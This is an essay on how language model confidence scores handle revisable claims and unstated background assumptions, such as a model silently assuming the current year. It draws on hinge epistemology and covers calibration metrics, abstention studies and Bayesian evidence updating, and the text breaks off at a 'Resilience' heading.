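# Revisable claims and background assumptions in language model confidence

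## Claims open to revision and assumptions taken for granted

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It answers questions by making these predictions repeatedly. To judge how far to trust an answer, users often ask for a confidence score, such as a stated percentage. They take this number to express the model's credence, which is its degree of belief in a claim, measured as a probability.

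Suppose that in 2026 someone asks a model how long ago European governments signed the Maastricht Treaty, and asks for a confidence score. The model replies that they signed it in 1992, that it is 97% confident of the date, and that this was 32 years ago. The date is right, but the 32 years is wrong because the model assumed that the current year was 2024. The reply doesn't state that assumption, and the 97% doesn't cover it.

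The date of signing is a *revisable claim* if the model's confidence in it falls when relevant contrary evidence arrives, such as a reliable scan of the treaty with a different date. The current year is a *background assumption*, meaning something a system relies on in answering or acting without having tested it, whether or not it states it. A claim can be both, since "revisable" describes how confidence in it responds to evidence and "background" describes how it came into use. If the user had put today's date in the question, the model might well have dropped 2024 at once. A background assumption can therefore be revisable and still produce a wrong answer if nothing prompts the model to revise it.

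### Hinges and the web of belief

Philosophers studied assumptions of this kind long before language models existed. In two papers, published in 1925 and 1939, the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore answered scepticism by listing things he claimed to know for certain, including that he had two hands and that the earth had existed long before his birth. Ludwig Wittgenstein spent part of the last eighteen months of his life writing notes on those papers, which his editors later published as *On Certainty*. He accepted the items on Moore's list but objected to calling them knowledge. *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer* (Wright, 2004) interprets his objection as being that knowledge comes from a completed enquiry, and Moore had never enquired into any of these things. For example, people who investigate the earth's age don't investigate whether it existed during the last hundred years.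 Our questions and doubts depend on such certainties as a door depends on its hinges, so philosophers now use *hinge* for a certainty that enquiry relies on and that is not ordinarily open to doubt.

Wittgenstein gives the example of a friend in New York who tells him over the telephone that the friend's young trees have buds of a certain kind. Wittgenstein comes to believe this, but the call does not strengthen his conviction that the earth exists. The report could count as evidence about the trees only because he already took the earth's existence for granted.

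Wright distinguishes several kinds of proposition under the one label. People shield some of them from contrary evidence. Someone who counts thirteen satsumas and seven bananas into a bowl, then counts all the fruit and gets twenty-one, will assume that they miscounted or that somebody added a piece, rather than conclude that 13 + 7 = 21. "I have two hands" normally works in the same way. Other certainties, such as one's own name, have so much evidence behind them that giving them up would cast doubt on the methods one uses for everything else. Wright reserves the term "Proper Hinges" for another group, which includes "the earth has existed for many years past". He argues that no evidence could count against these, and arguably none counts for them either, because old letters and fossils are evidence of a long past only to someone who already accepts that there was one.

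Wright then adds some more ordinary presuppositions, which he does not count as hinges. Someone who counts the books on a shelf and gets 26 takes for granted that their eyes and memory are working and that the books are not popping in and out of existence. They could check any of this, but each check would bring untested presuppositions of its own, so a rule that one must check everything would make enquiry impossible. Wright holds that a person is entitled to rely on such presuppositions as long as there is no specific reason for misgiving. The model's assumption that the year is 2024 is more like these presuppositions than like assumptions about the age of the earth. But the entitlement seems weak in the model's case, because people go on using a model long after its training text ends, which is a specific reason to doubt any year it takes from that text.

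It would be unwise to rely heavily on the exact wording of *On Certainty*. The essay *Wittgenstein on Hinges* stresses that the notes are first drafts and doubts that Wittgenstein held a theory of hinges at all. It draws on a dissertation by Brian Rogers, who argues that the editors assembled the middle of the book (§§66–299) from several notebooks of mixed content, and that Wittgenstein was dissatisfied with that material. The telephone call example comes from this part of the book, while the door hinge metaphor comes from notes he wrote in his last six weeks and valued more. Even close allies interpret the book differently. Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard, in *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty*, agree that hinges are not items of knowledge but disagree about whether they are propositions.

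W. V. Quine reached a similar view by a different argument. *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) argued against the supposed divide between truths that rest on meaning and truths that rest on fact, and against the idea that each meaningful statement can be translated on its own into terms for immediate experience. Quine replaced both with a *web of belief*, in which we test beliefs against experience in groups. When a prediction fails, at least one belief in the group must change, but the failure does not determine which. Any belief can in principle be revised. People usually give up a belief near the edge of the web, where little else depends on it, and give up central beliefs, including logic and arithmetic, last because so much else would have to change.

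Wittgenstein sometimes sounds much like Quine. He compared hardened propositions to a river-bed and the rest to the water, and he allowed that the bed can shift. The two views differ over Wright's Proper Hinges. In Quine's web, enough contrary experience could overturn any belief. If Wright is right, experience has no bearing at all on "the earth has existed for many years past". This matters for measuring *resilience*, which is how little a credence changes when new evidence arrives. A credence may stay the same because it is deeply entrenched, or because the supposed evidence had no bearing on it.

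A more basic objection is that the whole category is a mistake. In *Farewell to Hinge Propositions*, Schroeder (2024) sides with Hans-Johann Glock and largely with Moore in holding that the truisms are certain but are fallible empirical claims like any others. He argues that the fundamental things are the standards of rationality that lead us to treat such claims as certain in normal circumstances. Moyal-Sharrock takes the opposite view in *Animal in Epistemology*. She argues that mistakes come from negligence, fatigue or ignorance, and that a woman who sincerely believes she was never born has not made a mistake of that sort, so we would instead wonder about her English or her sanity.

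That seems a fair description of how people react when someone denies a truism, but it does not show that the truism couldn't be false. Wright himself describes a patient who wakes after surgery on a badly damaged hand and has to find out whether he still has two hands, so Schroeder looks right about at least that truism.

If Schroeder is right about all of them, there is no special list of propositions exempt from doubt. There can still be background assumptions, because a claim does not have to be infallible for somebody to rely on it without checking. For example, someone can take the current year for granted even though it is an ordinary empirical matter that they could be wrong about. Schroeder also keeps the distinction between the claims a thinker accepts and the standards the thinker uses to weigh evidence for them, and a model could go wrong in either.

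### Certainty, centrality and foundational status

Moore's truisms are misleading examples because they combine three properties that often occur separately. *Certainty* is how high the credence is. *Centrality* is how many other beliefs and inferences would have to change if one gave the claim up. A claim has *foundational status* in a particular enquiry when the enquiry relies on it without testing it. Wright gives a usable criterion for a presupposition, which is that doubting it would commit you to doubting the significance or competence of the enquiry itself.

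A claim can be certain and entirely peripheral. Someone glances at a bus ticket and is sure that the serial number ends in 7. It ends in 1; the print was smudged. They correct themselves, and nothing else they believe has to move. (It matters here that they only glanced. Had they checked the ticket five times in good light and asked two friends to look, giving up the 7 would begin to cast doubt on their eyesight and their friends, and the claim would no longer be so peripheral. Wright makes this point about a calculation that several people have double-checked.)

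Researchers are often uncertain of claims that are central to their work. Church's thesis is roughly the claim that a computer could carry out any calculation that a person could carry out by following fixed rules. Wright uses it to show that necessity and confidence are different, since someone can hold a claim tentatively while thinking that, if true, it is necessarily true. The thesis is also central, because much of the theory of computation would need rethinking if it failed, however tentatively a given mathematician accepts it.

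A claim can be foundational even if it is easily revised or held with low confidence. The person who counted 26 books relied on having counted correctly, but would readily give that up after a recount. The model that answered the treaty question relied on the year being 2024. Asked directly for the year, the same model might report only 60% confidence, but its answer about the treaty would still have depended entirely on the year being 2024. So a low confidence score for an assumption does not guarantee that the model treats it as uncertain when using it.

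### What can change an assumption

What counts as revisable in a language model depends on the means of revision. Text in the prompt can change the model's answers in one conversation, but it leaves the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) unchanged. Further training changes the weights and so affects every later conversation. Neither prompts nor training can change what belongs to the architecture, the fixed plan of calculation that uses the weights.

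The Alignment Forum post *Wittgenstein and ML* has a neat example of the last two. Suppose we want a network to judge from two photographs whether two children are siblings. Each photograph becomes a list of $n$ numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$. One design is

$$y_A(v_1,v_2)=\sigma(v_1^{\top}A\,v_2+b)$$

where $A$ is an $n\times n$ grid of learned numbers, $b$ is one more learned number, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1. Another is

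$$y_U(v_1,v_2)=\sigma(v_1^{\top}(U+U^{\top})\,v_2+b)$$

where $U$ has learned numbers only on and above its diagonal, and $U^{\top}$ is its mirror image.

Being siblings is symmetric: if Jack is Jill's sibling, Jill is Jack's. The first network gives the same score in both orders, for every possible pair of inputs, only if $A$ happens to equal its own mirror image. Training on real siblings will push it close to that. In the second network the grid in the middle is symmetric whatever numbers training puts into $U$. (It also has about half as much to learn. With $n=1000$ the first network has 1,000,001 adjustable numbers and the second has 500,501.)

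The two trained networks may look identical from the outside, but only the first can learn to score the two orders differently when retrained on a relation that is not symmetric, such as "is the older sibling of". No amount of training will change the second, so an engineer would have to replace its design. The post makes the same contrast with a logic program, where symmetry can be a stored premise or a rule of inference, and deleting a premise is a smaller change than altering the rules.

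*Wittgenstein and ML* identifies hinges, the assumptions taken for granted, with whatever is built into a system's architecture, and it counts beliefs such as "I am currently on Earth" as hinges. A reader objects in the comments that this belief and "101 is a prime number" both seem to sit in learned parameters, in brains and in language models alike. The objection seems correct for language models. The architecture fixes that the output will be a set of probabilities over a vocabulary of word-pieces, but it contains nothing about treaties or calendars. The assumption that it is 2024 is in the weights, and a line in the prompt may be enough to displace it. Another comment makes the more defensible point that input-output behaviour does not show whether a belief is built in or learned, since that depends on how the system acquired the belief and how the belief might change.

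Prompting is the easiest way to try to change a model's background assumptions, but its results are the hardest to interpret. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes model beliefs as far more dependent on context than those of people or animals, and notes that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A model told that the year is 1943 may answer accordingly, but its answers alone may not show whether it has revised its assumption or is playing along.

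Even without new evidence, the same model can give different probabilities for the same case in two conversations. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about a case in several independent passages of text, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each passage. Typically, about half the variation in the probabilities for a given case was due to which passage the model was continuing. A credence measured in one conversation therefore depends partly on that conversation as well as on the model's weights.

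### What it takes to attribute a credence

All of this assumes that it makes sense to speak of a model's credences. Two of the three claims in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) address this assumption. The semantic claim is that scientists who attribute confidence to a model generally mean it literally. For instance, researchers worry that a model might merely imitate a well-calibrated person, which wouldn't matter if they only wanted a useful number. The metaphysical claim is that models plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. Credences would explain how a model can describe a space it has moved through by text commands, but statistical patterns in language might explain that too.

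The epistemic claim is the most troublesome for anyone who measures confidence, because it holds that even if models have credences, the usual methods may not find them. A stated percentage is the result of a random draw, and the model could have stated another. Asking a hundred times and counting the answers helps, but the counts depend on sampling settings that the user chooses. The probability of the word "Yes" is not enough either, since "sure" and "absolutely" also affirm. One can add the probabilities of these words, but "probably" expresses a different attitude, and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 70% chance of "Yes" with a 12% chance of "probably" into one credence.

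They mean credences in a mentalist sense, as real internal states that help cause behaviour. On an older and less demanding view, credences are whatever numbers make sense of an agent's choices. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker has a related account of belief, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes in discussing whether AI agents have beliefs. Roughly, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if that thing, along with your other beliefs, were true.

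A behavioural definition of credence is enough for tests of revisability. On this definition, a model has high credence in a claim if its answers and choices are the ones we would expect from an agent that was confident of it. Results based on this definition leave open what, if anything, inside the model counts as a belief.

Smolin and Wilder tested whether the reading is useful. They took 500 cases in each of three areas (screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments) and asked a range of models 16 questions about each case. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then inferred a single hidden number per case, the supposed degree of belief, from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly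 roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. For the best models, one plainly stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the full set of responses.

This result somewhat weakens the epistemic worry, at least for strong models and in the behavioural sense, because the confidence such a model states is consistent with how it acts. But the tasks were all one-off decisions about yes-or-no questions, and the result may not extend to longer work in which a model relies on an assumption it never states.

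The behavioural reading at least makes clear what such reliance is. "32 years ago" is correct if the year is 2024, so a model disposed to give answers of that kind is relying on 2024, whether or not it mentions the year. A single reply is weak evidence of the disposition, since a model that took the year to be 2026 and subtracted badly could also have produced 32. It is better to also ask how old someone born in 1990 turns this year and how many years remain until 2030. If the answers are 34 and 6, bad arithmetic is no longer a good explanation.

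## What a confidence score measures and what calibration leaves out

The 97% in the treaty example could have come from several procedures, and each picks up some kinds of doubt and misses others.

### Ways of obtaining a score

The most direct procedure is to read off the probability that the model assigned to its answer. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the model computes a number $z_i$ and converts these numbers into probabilities by

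$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ spreads the probabilities out when it is high and concentrates them when it is low. In a multiple-choice question with lettered options, each answer is a single token, so the probability of "B" can serve as the confidence score for B. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that Anthropic's largest models were well calibrated in this format, meaning that about 80% of the answers with a probability near 80% were correct. Calibration got worse when one of the options was "none of the above". It also looked poor after further training on human feedback, though adjusting the temperature mostly fixed that.

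For open-ended questions, no single token's probability measures the model's confidence in an answer, because the model divides its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Answer-token probability also depends on all the text before the answer, including any reasoning the model wrote itself. If a model has already written that it is 2024 and that 2024 − 1992 = 32, the probability of "32" as the final answer will be close to 1, however doubtful the year was.

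For open-ended questions, Kadavath and colleagues used a score they called P(True). The model proposes an answer, a new prompt asks whether that answer is true or false, and the score is the probability of "True". This replaces the many possible wordings of an answer with one yes-or-no question. The models tended to overrate their own answers, and they judged better when the prompt also showed several of their other attempts. P(True) can catch an error that is visible on a second look. But the same weights produce the answer and the check, so a model that assumed the year was 2024 when answering will probably assume it again when checking.

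They also trained an extra output to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. This score, called P(IK) for "I know", rose when a relevant source document came before the question. They acknowledge that the score may partly measure how hard the question is for anyone.

Asking the model to state its confidence is simpler and works even when a company hides the token probabilities. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), four models rated their answers on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings correlated with the token probabilities at only about 0.3 to 0.4, so one is a poor substitute for the other. Sometimes a stated number carries almost no information. In a companion study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran,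 2026), Google's Gemma 4 31B rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after each question in a hard multiple-choice exam, and it gave 100 more than 98% of the time.

Another approach is to ask the same question repeatedly and see whether the answers agree. If $c$ of $K$ further samples contradict the original answer, the score is $1-c/K$. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, used this score to estimate how much confidence phrases such as "I think" convey in 13 models. Within one set of questions, a phrase's average agreement score predicted agreement on new questions with an error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On a different set of questions, the error grew to between 0.12 and 0.29. So if a model's "I think" corresponds to 80% confidence on trivia, it would be risky to apply that figure to its medical answers.

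*Semantic entropy* is a refinement of agreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, putting two answers together if each implied the other. If a fraction $p_k$ of the samples falls into group $k$, a simple version of the score is

$$-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

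Suppose a model is asked ten times for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, and it names one variant of a protein seven times and another variant three times. The semantic entropy of its answers is then about 0.88 bits. If all ten answers meant the same thing, it would be 0, however varied the wording. When a wrong answer was compared with a right one, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong answer about 79% of the time, while P(True) was lower for the wrong answer about 70% of the time. Grouping answers by meaning can fail, as when "1998" was separated from "1 October 1998", which made a consistent model look uncertain.

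The more important limit is one that Farquhar and colleagues state themselves: the method detects arbitrary errors but doesn't help when a model is wrong in the same way every time. A model that takes the year to be 2024 can answer "32 years" in all ten samples and get a semantic entropy of 0. (Perfect agreement can also vanish when the surrounding text changes.)

### Checking scores against results

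Calibration is usually summarised by the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. The tester sorts $N$ answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers $n_m$ in each bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between each confidence score $p_i$ and the result $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

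$$\text{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and both get seven right. Model A gives five answers at 0.9 confidence, four of them correct, and five at 0.6, three of them correct. Model B gives all ten answers at 0.7.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.5 × \|0.8 − 0.9\| + 0.5 × \|0.6 − 0.6\| = 0.05 | \|0.7 − 0.7\| = 0 |
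| Brier score | (4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.205 | (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.210 |

Model B has a perfect ECE even though its scores don't help a user decide which answers to trust. Model A has a slightly better Brier score because that measure also depends on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A third measure, AUROC, depends only on this separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting ties as half. Model A's AUROC is 0.62 and model B's is 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

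*Truth for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) describes a real system very like model B. Cochinescu built software around a small language model to decide whether to assert each claim, hedge it or decline to answer, and compared it with a version that asserted everything. Each assertion counted as 0.9 confidence. Because the answers happened to be about 90% accurate overall, the version that asserted everything had an ECE of at most 0.035, while the more careful version had an ECE of at least 0.25.

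### An assumption shared by every question

All of these measures compare scores with results in a fixed context. Two models could each give 100 answers at 0.9 confidence and get 90 right, so that both have an ECE of 0. If each question then comes with a reliable document that contradicts the model's answer, one model's confidence in that answer might drop to 0.2 while the other's stays at 0.9. The original ECE couldn't have shown which model's claims were revisable. That requires a separate experiment that supplies evidence and measures *resilience*.

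Calibration can also miss background assumptions because a test run while an assumption holds doesn't show how accurate the scores will be once it fails. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about the current tax thresholds in some country, each at 0.9, and takes all its figures from the tables for 2024. A tester who checks the answers in 2024 finds 90 correct, so the ECE is 0. By 2026 the government has raised most of the thresholds, and only 10 of the same answers are correct. The ECE is now |0.1 − 0.9| = 0.8, although the model and its scores haven't changed.

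Asking 10,000 questions instead of 100 would have given the tester in 2024 a more precise estimate of accuracy while the 2024 tables apply, but the whole set would still have counted as a single observation of whether they apply. Cochinescu had a milder version of this problem, because his 120 test conversations all drew on the same 60 facts about countries. In one analysis, the software's AUROC was 0.66, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 0.73 if the conversations are treated as independent. Resampling by fact widens the interval to 0.45 to 0.89, which includes 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

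A calibration test can detect an assumption that holds for some items and fails for others. If the tables applied to only 80 of the 100 tax questions, the model would get 72 of those 80 and 2 of the other 20 right, for a total of 74, and the ECE would be 0.16. But whoever writes the test has to think of varying the assumption.

### Putting the assumption back into the score

Let $H$ be the claim that a particular threshold is correct and $B$ the assumption that the 2024 tables still apply. The overall credence in $H$ should be

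$$P(H)=P(H\mid B)\,P(B)+P(H\mid \text{not }B)\,P(\text{not }B)$$

Suppose $P(H\mid B)$ is 0.95, there is an 80% chance the tables still apply, and if they don't, there is a 10% chance this threshold stayed the same anyway. Then $P(H)=0.95\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.78$. A model that assumes $B$ reports 0.95, which is reasonable for $P(H\mid B)$ but too high for $P(H)$.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes the same point about calculations of catastrophic risk. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is the probability *given that the argument is sound*, and the theory, the model or the arithmetic may be wrong. This matters most for tiny probabilities. If a calculation puts a risk at one in a billion, but one such calculation in a thousand is badly wrong and the risk in those cases is one in a thousand, the overall risk is about one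 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the calculation is wrong.

An ordinary calibration test can make the problem worse. If the tables apply during the test, 95% of the answers are correct. A model that reports 0.95 then has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of about 0.05. A model that reports 0.78 to allow for uncertainty about the tables has an ECE of 0.17 and a Brier score of about 0.08, so it looks underconfident. If the test covered many situations and the tables had changed in a fifth of them, the model reporting 0.78 would do better, with a Brier score of about 0.17 against 0.20. But if developers adjust the temperature on test questions from a single year, they will push 0.78 up towards 0.95 and remove a justified doubt.

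Asking the model for $P(B)$ separately partly repairs this. A user can ask how likely it is that the 2024 tables still apply, ask the tax question again on the assumption that they do, and multiply the two probabilities. Even without a figure for $P(H\mid\text{not }B)$, the values above put $P(H)$ between 0.76 and 0.96. It is better to do this arithmetic outside the model, because the model's own answers may not reflect the doubt it reports.

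If the model's original 0.78 already allowed for the tables changing, treating it as $P(H\mid B)$ counts that doubt twice and gives 0.64, which is too low. Stipulating $B$ in the prompt is a partial check. If the score then rises from 0.78 to 0.95, the original score probably included the doubt. The stated $P(B)$ is also a confidence score, with assumptions of its own. Most answers rely on more than one assumption, and ten independent assumptions with a 98% chance each have only about an 82% chance of all being true.

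The case is harder when nobody has thought to name $B$. Asking the model to list its assumptions may well turn up something useful, but the list is least likely to include those that the model and the user both take for granted. The remaining option is to let $B$ stand for "every assumption I haven't thought of is true" and estimate its probability from how often similar answers failed for reasons nobody foresaw. This would at least stop a system from reporting 99.9% confidence in a field where unforeseen problems make one answer in fifty wrong. But it lowers every score in the field alike, without indicating which answers to doubt or which assumption to check, and the past record is a guide only if unforeseen failures are about as common now as they were then.

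### Whether models act on their confidence

A score that is too high does more damage if the model uses something like it to decide what to do. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models do this by seeing when they choose not to answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o first answered 1,000 four-option factual questions with no option to abstain and got 63.7% right. The researchers measured its confidence by token probability, after adjusting the temperature on a separate 1,000 questions. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and warned that some might have no correct answer, though all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right.

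Confidence in the first round predicted whether the model would abstain in the second. Its effect was roughly ten times that of the question's difficulty, its topic or wording, or how easily a search found relevant text on Wikipedia. At about 77% confidence, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer. The chance of abstaining fell gradually as confidence rose, by about twelve percentage points for every ten points of confidence.

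This is only a correlation, so the researchers also intervened on Gemma 3 27B, whose internal activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) can be inspected. They took the average activations on 25 high-confidence questions, subtracted the average on 25 low-confidence ones, and added or subtracted multiples of the difference while the model responded to 500 other questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without intervention, 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. Using a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed 67.1% of the effect to probability moving between the abstain option and the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

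This is good evidence that a direction in the activations controls abstention, but it seems weaker as evidence that the direction represents confidence in the answer. The researchers selected high- and low-confidence questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the abstain option (option 5). A vector built from that contrast might partly encode a tendency to choose option 5, and probability moving away from option 5 is very close to the outcome they wanted to explain.

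In a final round, the researchers told the models to abstain below a stated confidence threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was far more cautious than instructed. When it was 80% confident, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. The same prompt had little effect on Gemma 3, and the researchers had to try twenty rewordings to find one that worked well.

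In a companion study, Kumaran tested what stated confidence tracks. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence, and were told only afterwards to choose between showing the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Such a gap could arise simply because a model applies a cut-off to its confidence when choosing, which would make confidence an excellent predictor of the choice. So, in the four models that didn't write out their reasoning, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Token probability showed no such gap on average. In these experiments, a stated confidence of 95% was therefore better evidence that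 the model would choose to show its answer than that the answer was right.

Other results suggest that models make poor use of their confidence when the stakes change. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, offered one point for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer. Answering with confidence $c$ is worthwhile if $c-(1-c)\lambda\ge0$, that is, if

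$$c\ge\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 1 the threshold is 50%, and with a penalty of 100 it is about 99%. The researchers varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 for ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and the models still answered almost every question. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-mini followed the rule implied by its stated confidence only about 26% of the time when penalties were high. When the researchers applied the rule for it, its average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, improved from −0.54 to −0.09.

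Wang and colleagues also criticize the models because their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty. That seems unfair, since a penalty is not evidence about the answer and so shouldn't change a credence. The failure to abstain is a real fault, but it doesn't contradict Kumaran and colleagues, whose models were more likely to abstain on questions where their confidence was lower. A model can do that and still put its cut-off for abstaining in the wrong place when the penalty for an error changes. The failure also fits with Smolin and Wilder's results, which concerned the ranking of cases rather than the position of the cut-off.

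Applying the rule from outside doesn't help when the score leaves out an assumption. With a penalty of 9, the threshold is 0.9. In the tax example, a model that reports 0.95 will answer and expect to gain half a point per question. If its credence is 0.78 after allowing for the tables, the expected result is a loss of 1.2 points per question, and it should have abstained.

### Ignorance and ambiguity

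A low score can also mislead, because it may reflect an unclear question rather than a gap in the model's knowledge. Researchers call uncertainty *epistemic* if it comes from a lack of knowledge and *aleatoric* if it comes from the question or the process behind it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a fair coin, where no further information about the coin would improve on a forecast of 50%. In language, aleatoric uncertainty usually comes from ambiguity. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that a model can have the knowledge to answer and still produce several valid responses, because the question has more than one reading or the answer has more than one phrasing. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a 2025 proof that agreement across samples is guaranteed to track epistemic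 uncertainty only when there is no aleatoric uncertainty. In the accompanying tests, scores based on agreement did little better than chance on ambiguous questions.

One way to separate the two is to have a model write several clarified versions of the question and then answer each of them. If $Y$ is the answer, $x$ the question, $c$ a clarification and $\mathcal{H}$ entropy, the part due to ambiguity is

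$$\mathcal{H}(Y\mid x)-\mathbb{E}_{c}\bigl[\mathcal{H}(Y\mid x,c)\bigr]$$

This is the average amount of uncertainty that clarifying the question removes. For example, "When did the series *The Office* end?" could mean the British or the American series. If the two readings are equally likely and the model is sure of a different year for each, the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Clarifying the question removes all of it, so the method correctly attributes all the uncertainty to ambiguity.

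Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, show how the model's ignorance can distort this estimate. If the model only knows about the American series and gives the same year for both, the formula yields 0, as if the question were perfectly clear. If it gives different answers to two clarifications that mean the same thing, the formula overstates the ambiguity. They propose leaving out the answers, grouping the clarifications by meaning and computing the entropy of the groups. Neither method distinguishes ambiguous questions from clear ones very well, but the new one raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.609 to 0.633, while generating between a twenty-sixth and a quarter as much text.

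These methods are also of little help with background assumptions. The model could check whether the 2024 tax tables still apply, so the uncertainty about it is epistemic. But this uncertainty produces no disagreement between samples if they all rely on the same tables. It could appear as an ambiguity ("do you mean the thresholds for 2024 or for 2026?"), but only if the model that writes the clarifications writes one about the year.

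### Recording where a claim came from

Cochinescu's proposal is to store the source of each claim next to its confidence score. His software distinguishes claims that come from the model's own parameters, claims it retrieved from a collection of documents, claims it inferred by a rule and claims the user told it. The source and the score together determine how strongly the system may express the claim:

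| Source | Score below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.75 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's parameters | decline | weak hedge | assert |
| Retrieved document | weak hedge | strong hedge | assert |
| Inference | decline | weak hedge | strong hedge |
| User | weak hedge | strong hedge | strong hedge |

Recording the source modestly reduced the rate of confidently asserted falsehoods, from 3.05% to 1.82%, short of the two-point improvement Cochinescu had set as the target beforehand. The choice of confidence score mattered more. The system's wording separated correct from incorrect claims with an AUROC of 0.66 when the score was agreement across samples, but only 0.41, apparently worse than chance, when it was token probability. The restriction on inferences also made the system hedge answers that were usually correct. Answers with a strong hedge (the more confident of the two hedges) were nearly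 all inferences, and 96.8% of them were accurate. Since the model was tiny by current standards and the test had only 60 facts, these numbers might not hold for a larger system.

In the treaty example, this system would presumably label "32 years ago" as an inference and hedge it, which is better than stating it flatly. But it would hedge a correct calculation in the same way, because the label records only that the claim was inferred, not its premises. If the record listed the premises "signed in 1992" and "the current year is 2024", a reader could spot the mistake immediately. Separate software can keep such a record when it carries out the inference by a known rule. But when a language model produces "32 years" directly, the current year may never appear as a step that could be recorded.

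## How far confidence moves when evidence arrives

A tester can check directly whether a claim is revisable by giving the model evidence against it. The tester asks a question, elicits a confidence score, supplies evidence of known strength, and elicits a second score for the same claim. The tester then compares the change in confidence with the change that Bayes' rule prescribes for that evidence.

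### How large the shift should be

The strength of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*: how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 0.95 becomes 19 to 1. For a claim $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$\log\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\log\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}+\log\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

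The new log-odds are the old log-odds plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a model is 95% confident that the answer to a two-option question is A, and a reference source that is right 90% of the time gives B. The source would give B 10% of the time if A were correct and 90% of the time if B were correct, so the likelihood ratio for A is 1/9. The odds of A fall from 19 to about 2.1, so the model's confidence should fall from 95% to about 68%. Reporting 90% after seeing the source's answer would be an underreaction, and reporting 30% would be an overreaction.

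The same evidence should lower the confidence of a model that starts at 0.999 only to 0.991. The first model loses 27 percentage points and the second loses less than one, although the shift in log-odds is identical. A tester who looked only at percentages could easily conclude, wrongly, that no evidence would change the second model's confidence in its claim.

When several pieces of evidence arrive, the shifts they cause are added together. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) uses this form of the rule to monitor a model's reasoning, with one term for each observation. Each term has to account for the earlier evidence, so that an agency report copied by two newspapers isn't counted twice.

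*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that when a question has more than two options, the strength of a source's evidence depends on both its accuracy and which mistakes it tends to make. Suppose a source that is right 70% of the time on four-option questions answers B. If its errors are spread evenly across the wrong options, it would answer B 10% of the time when A is correct, so the odds of B over A should rise sevenfold. If all its errors on questions where A is correct are B, it would answer B 30% of the time on them, so the odds should rise by a factor of only 2.3.

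### Resilience

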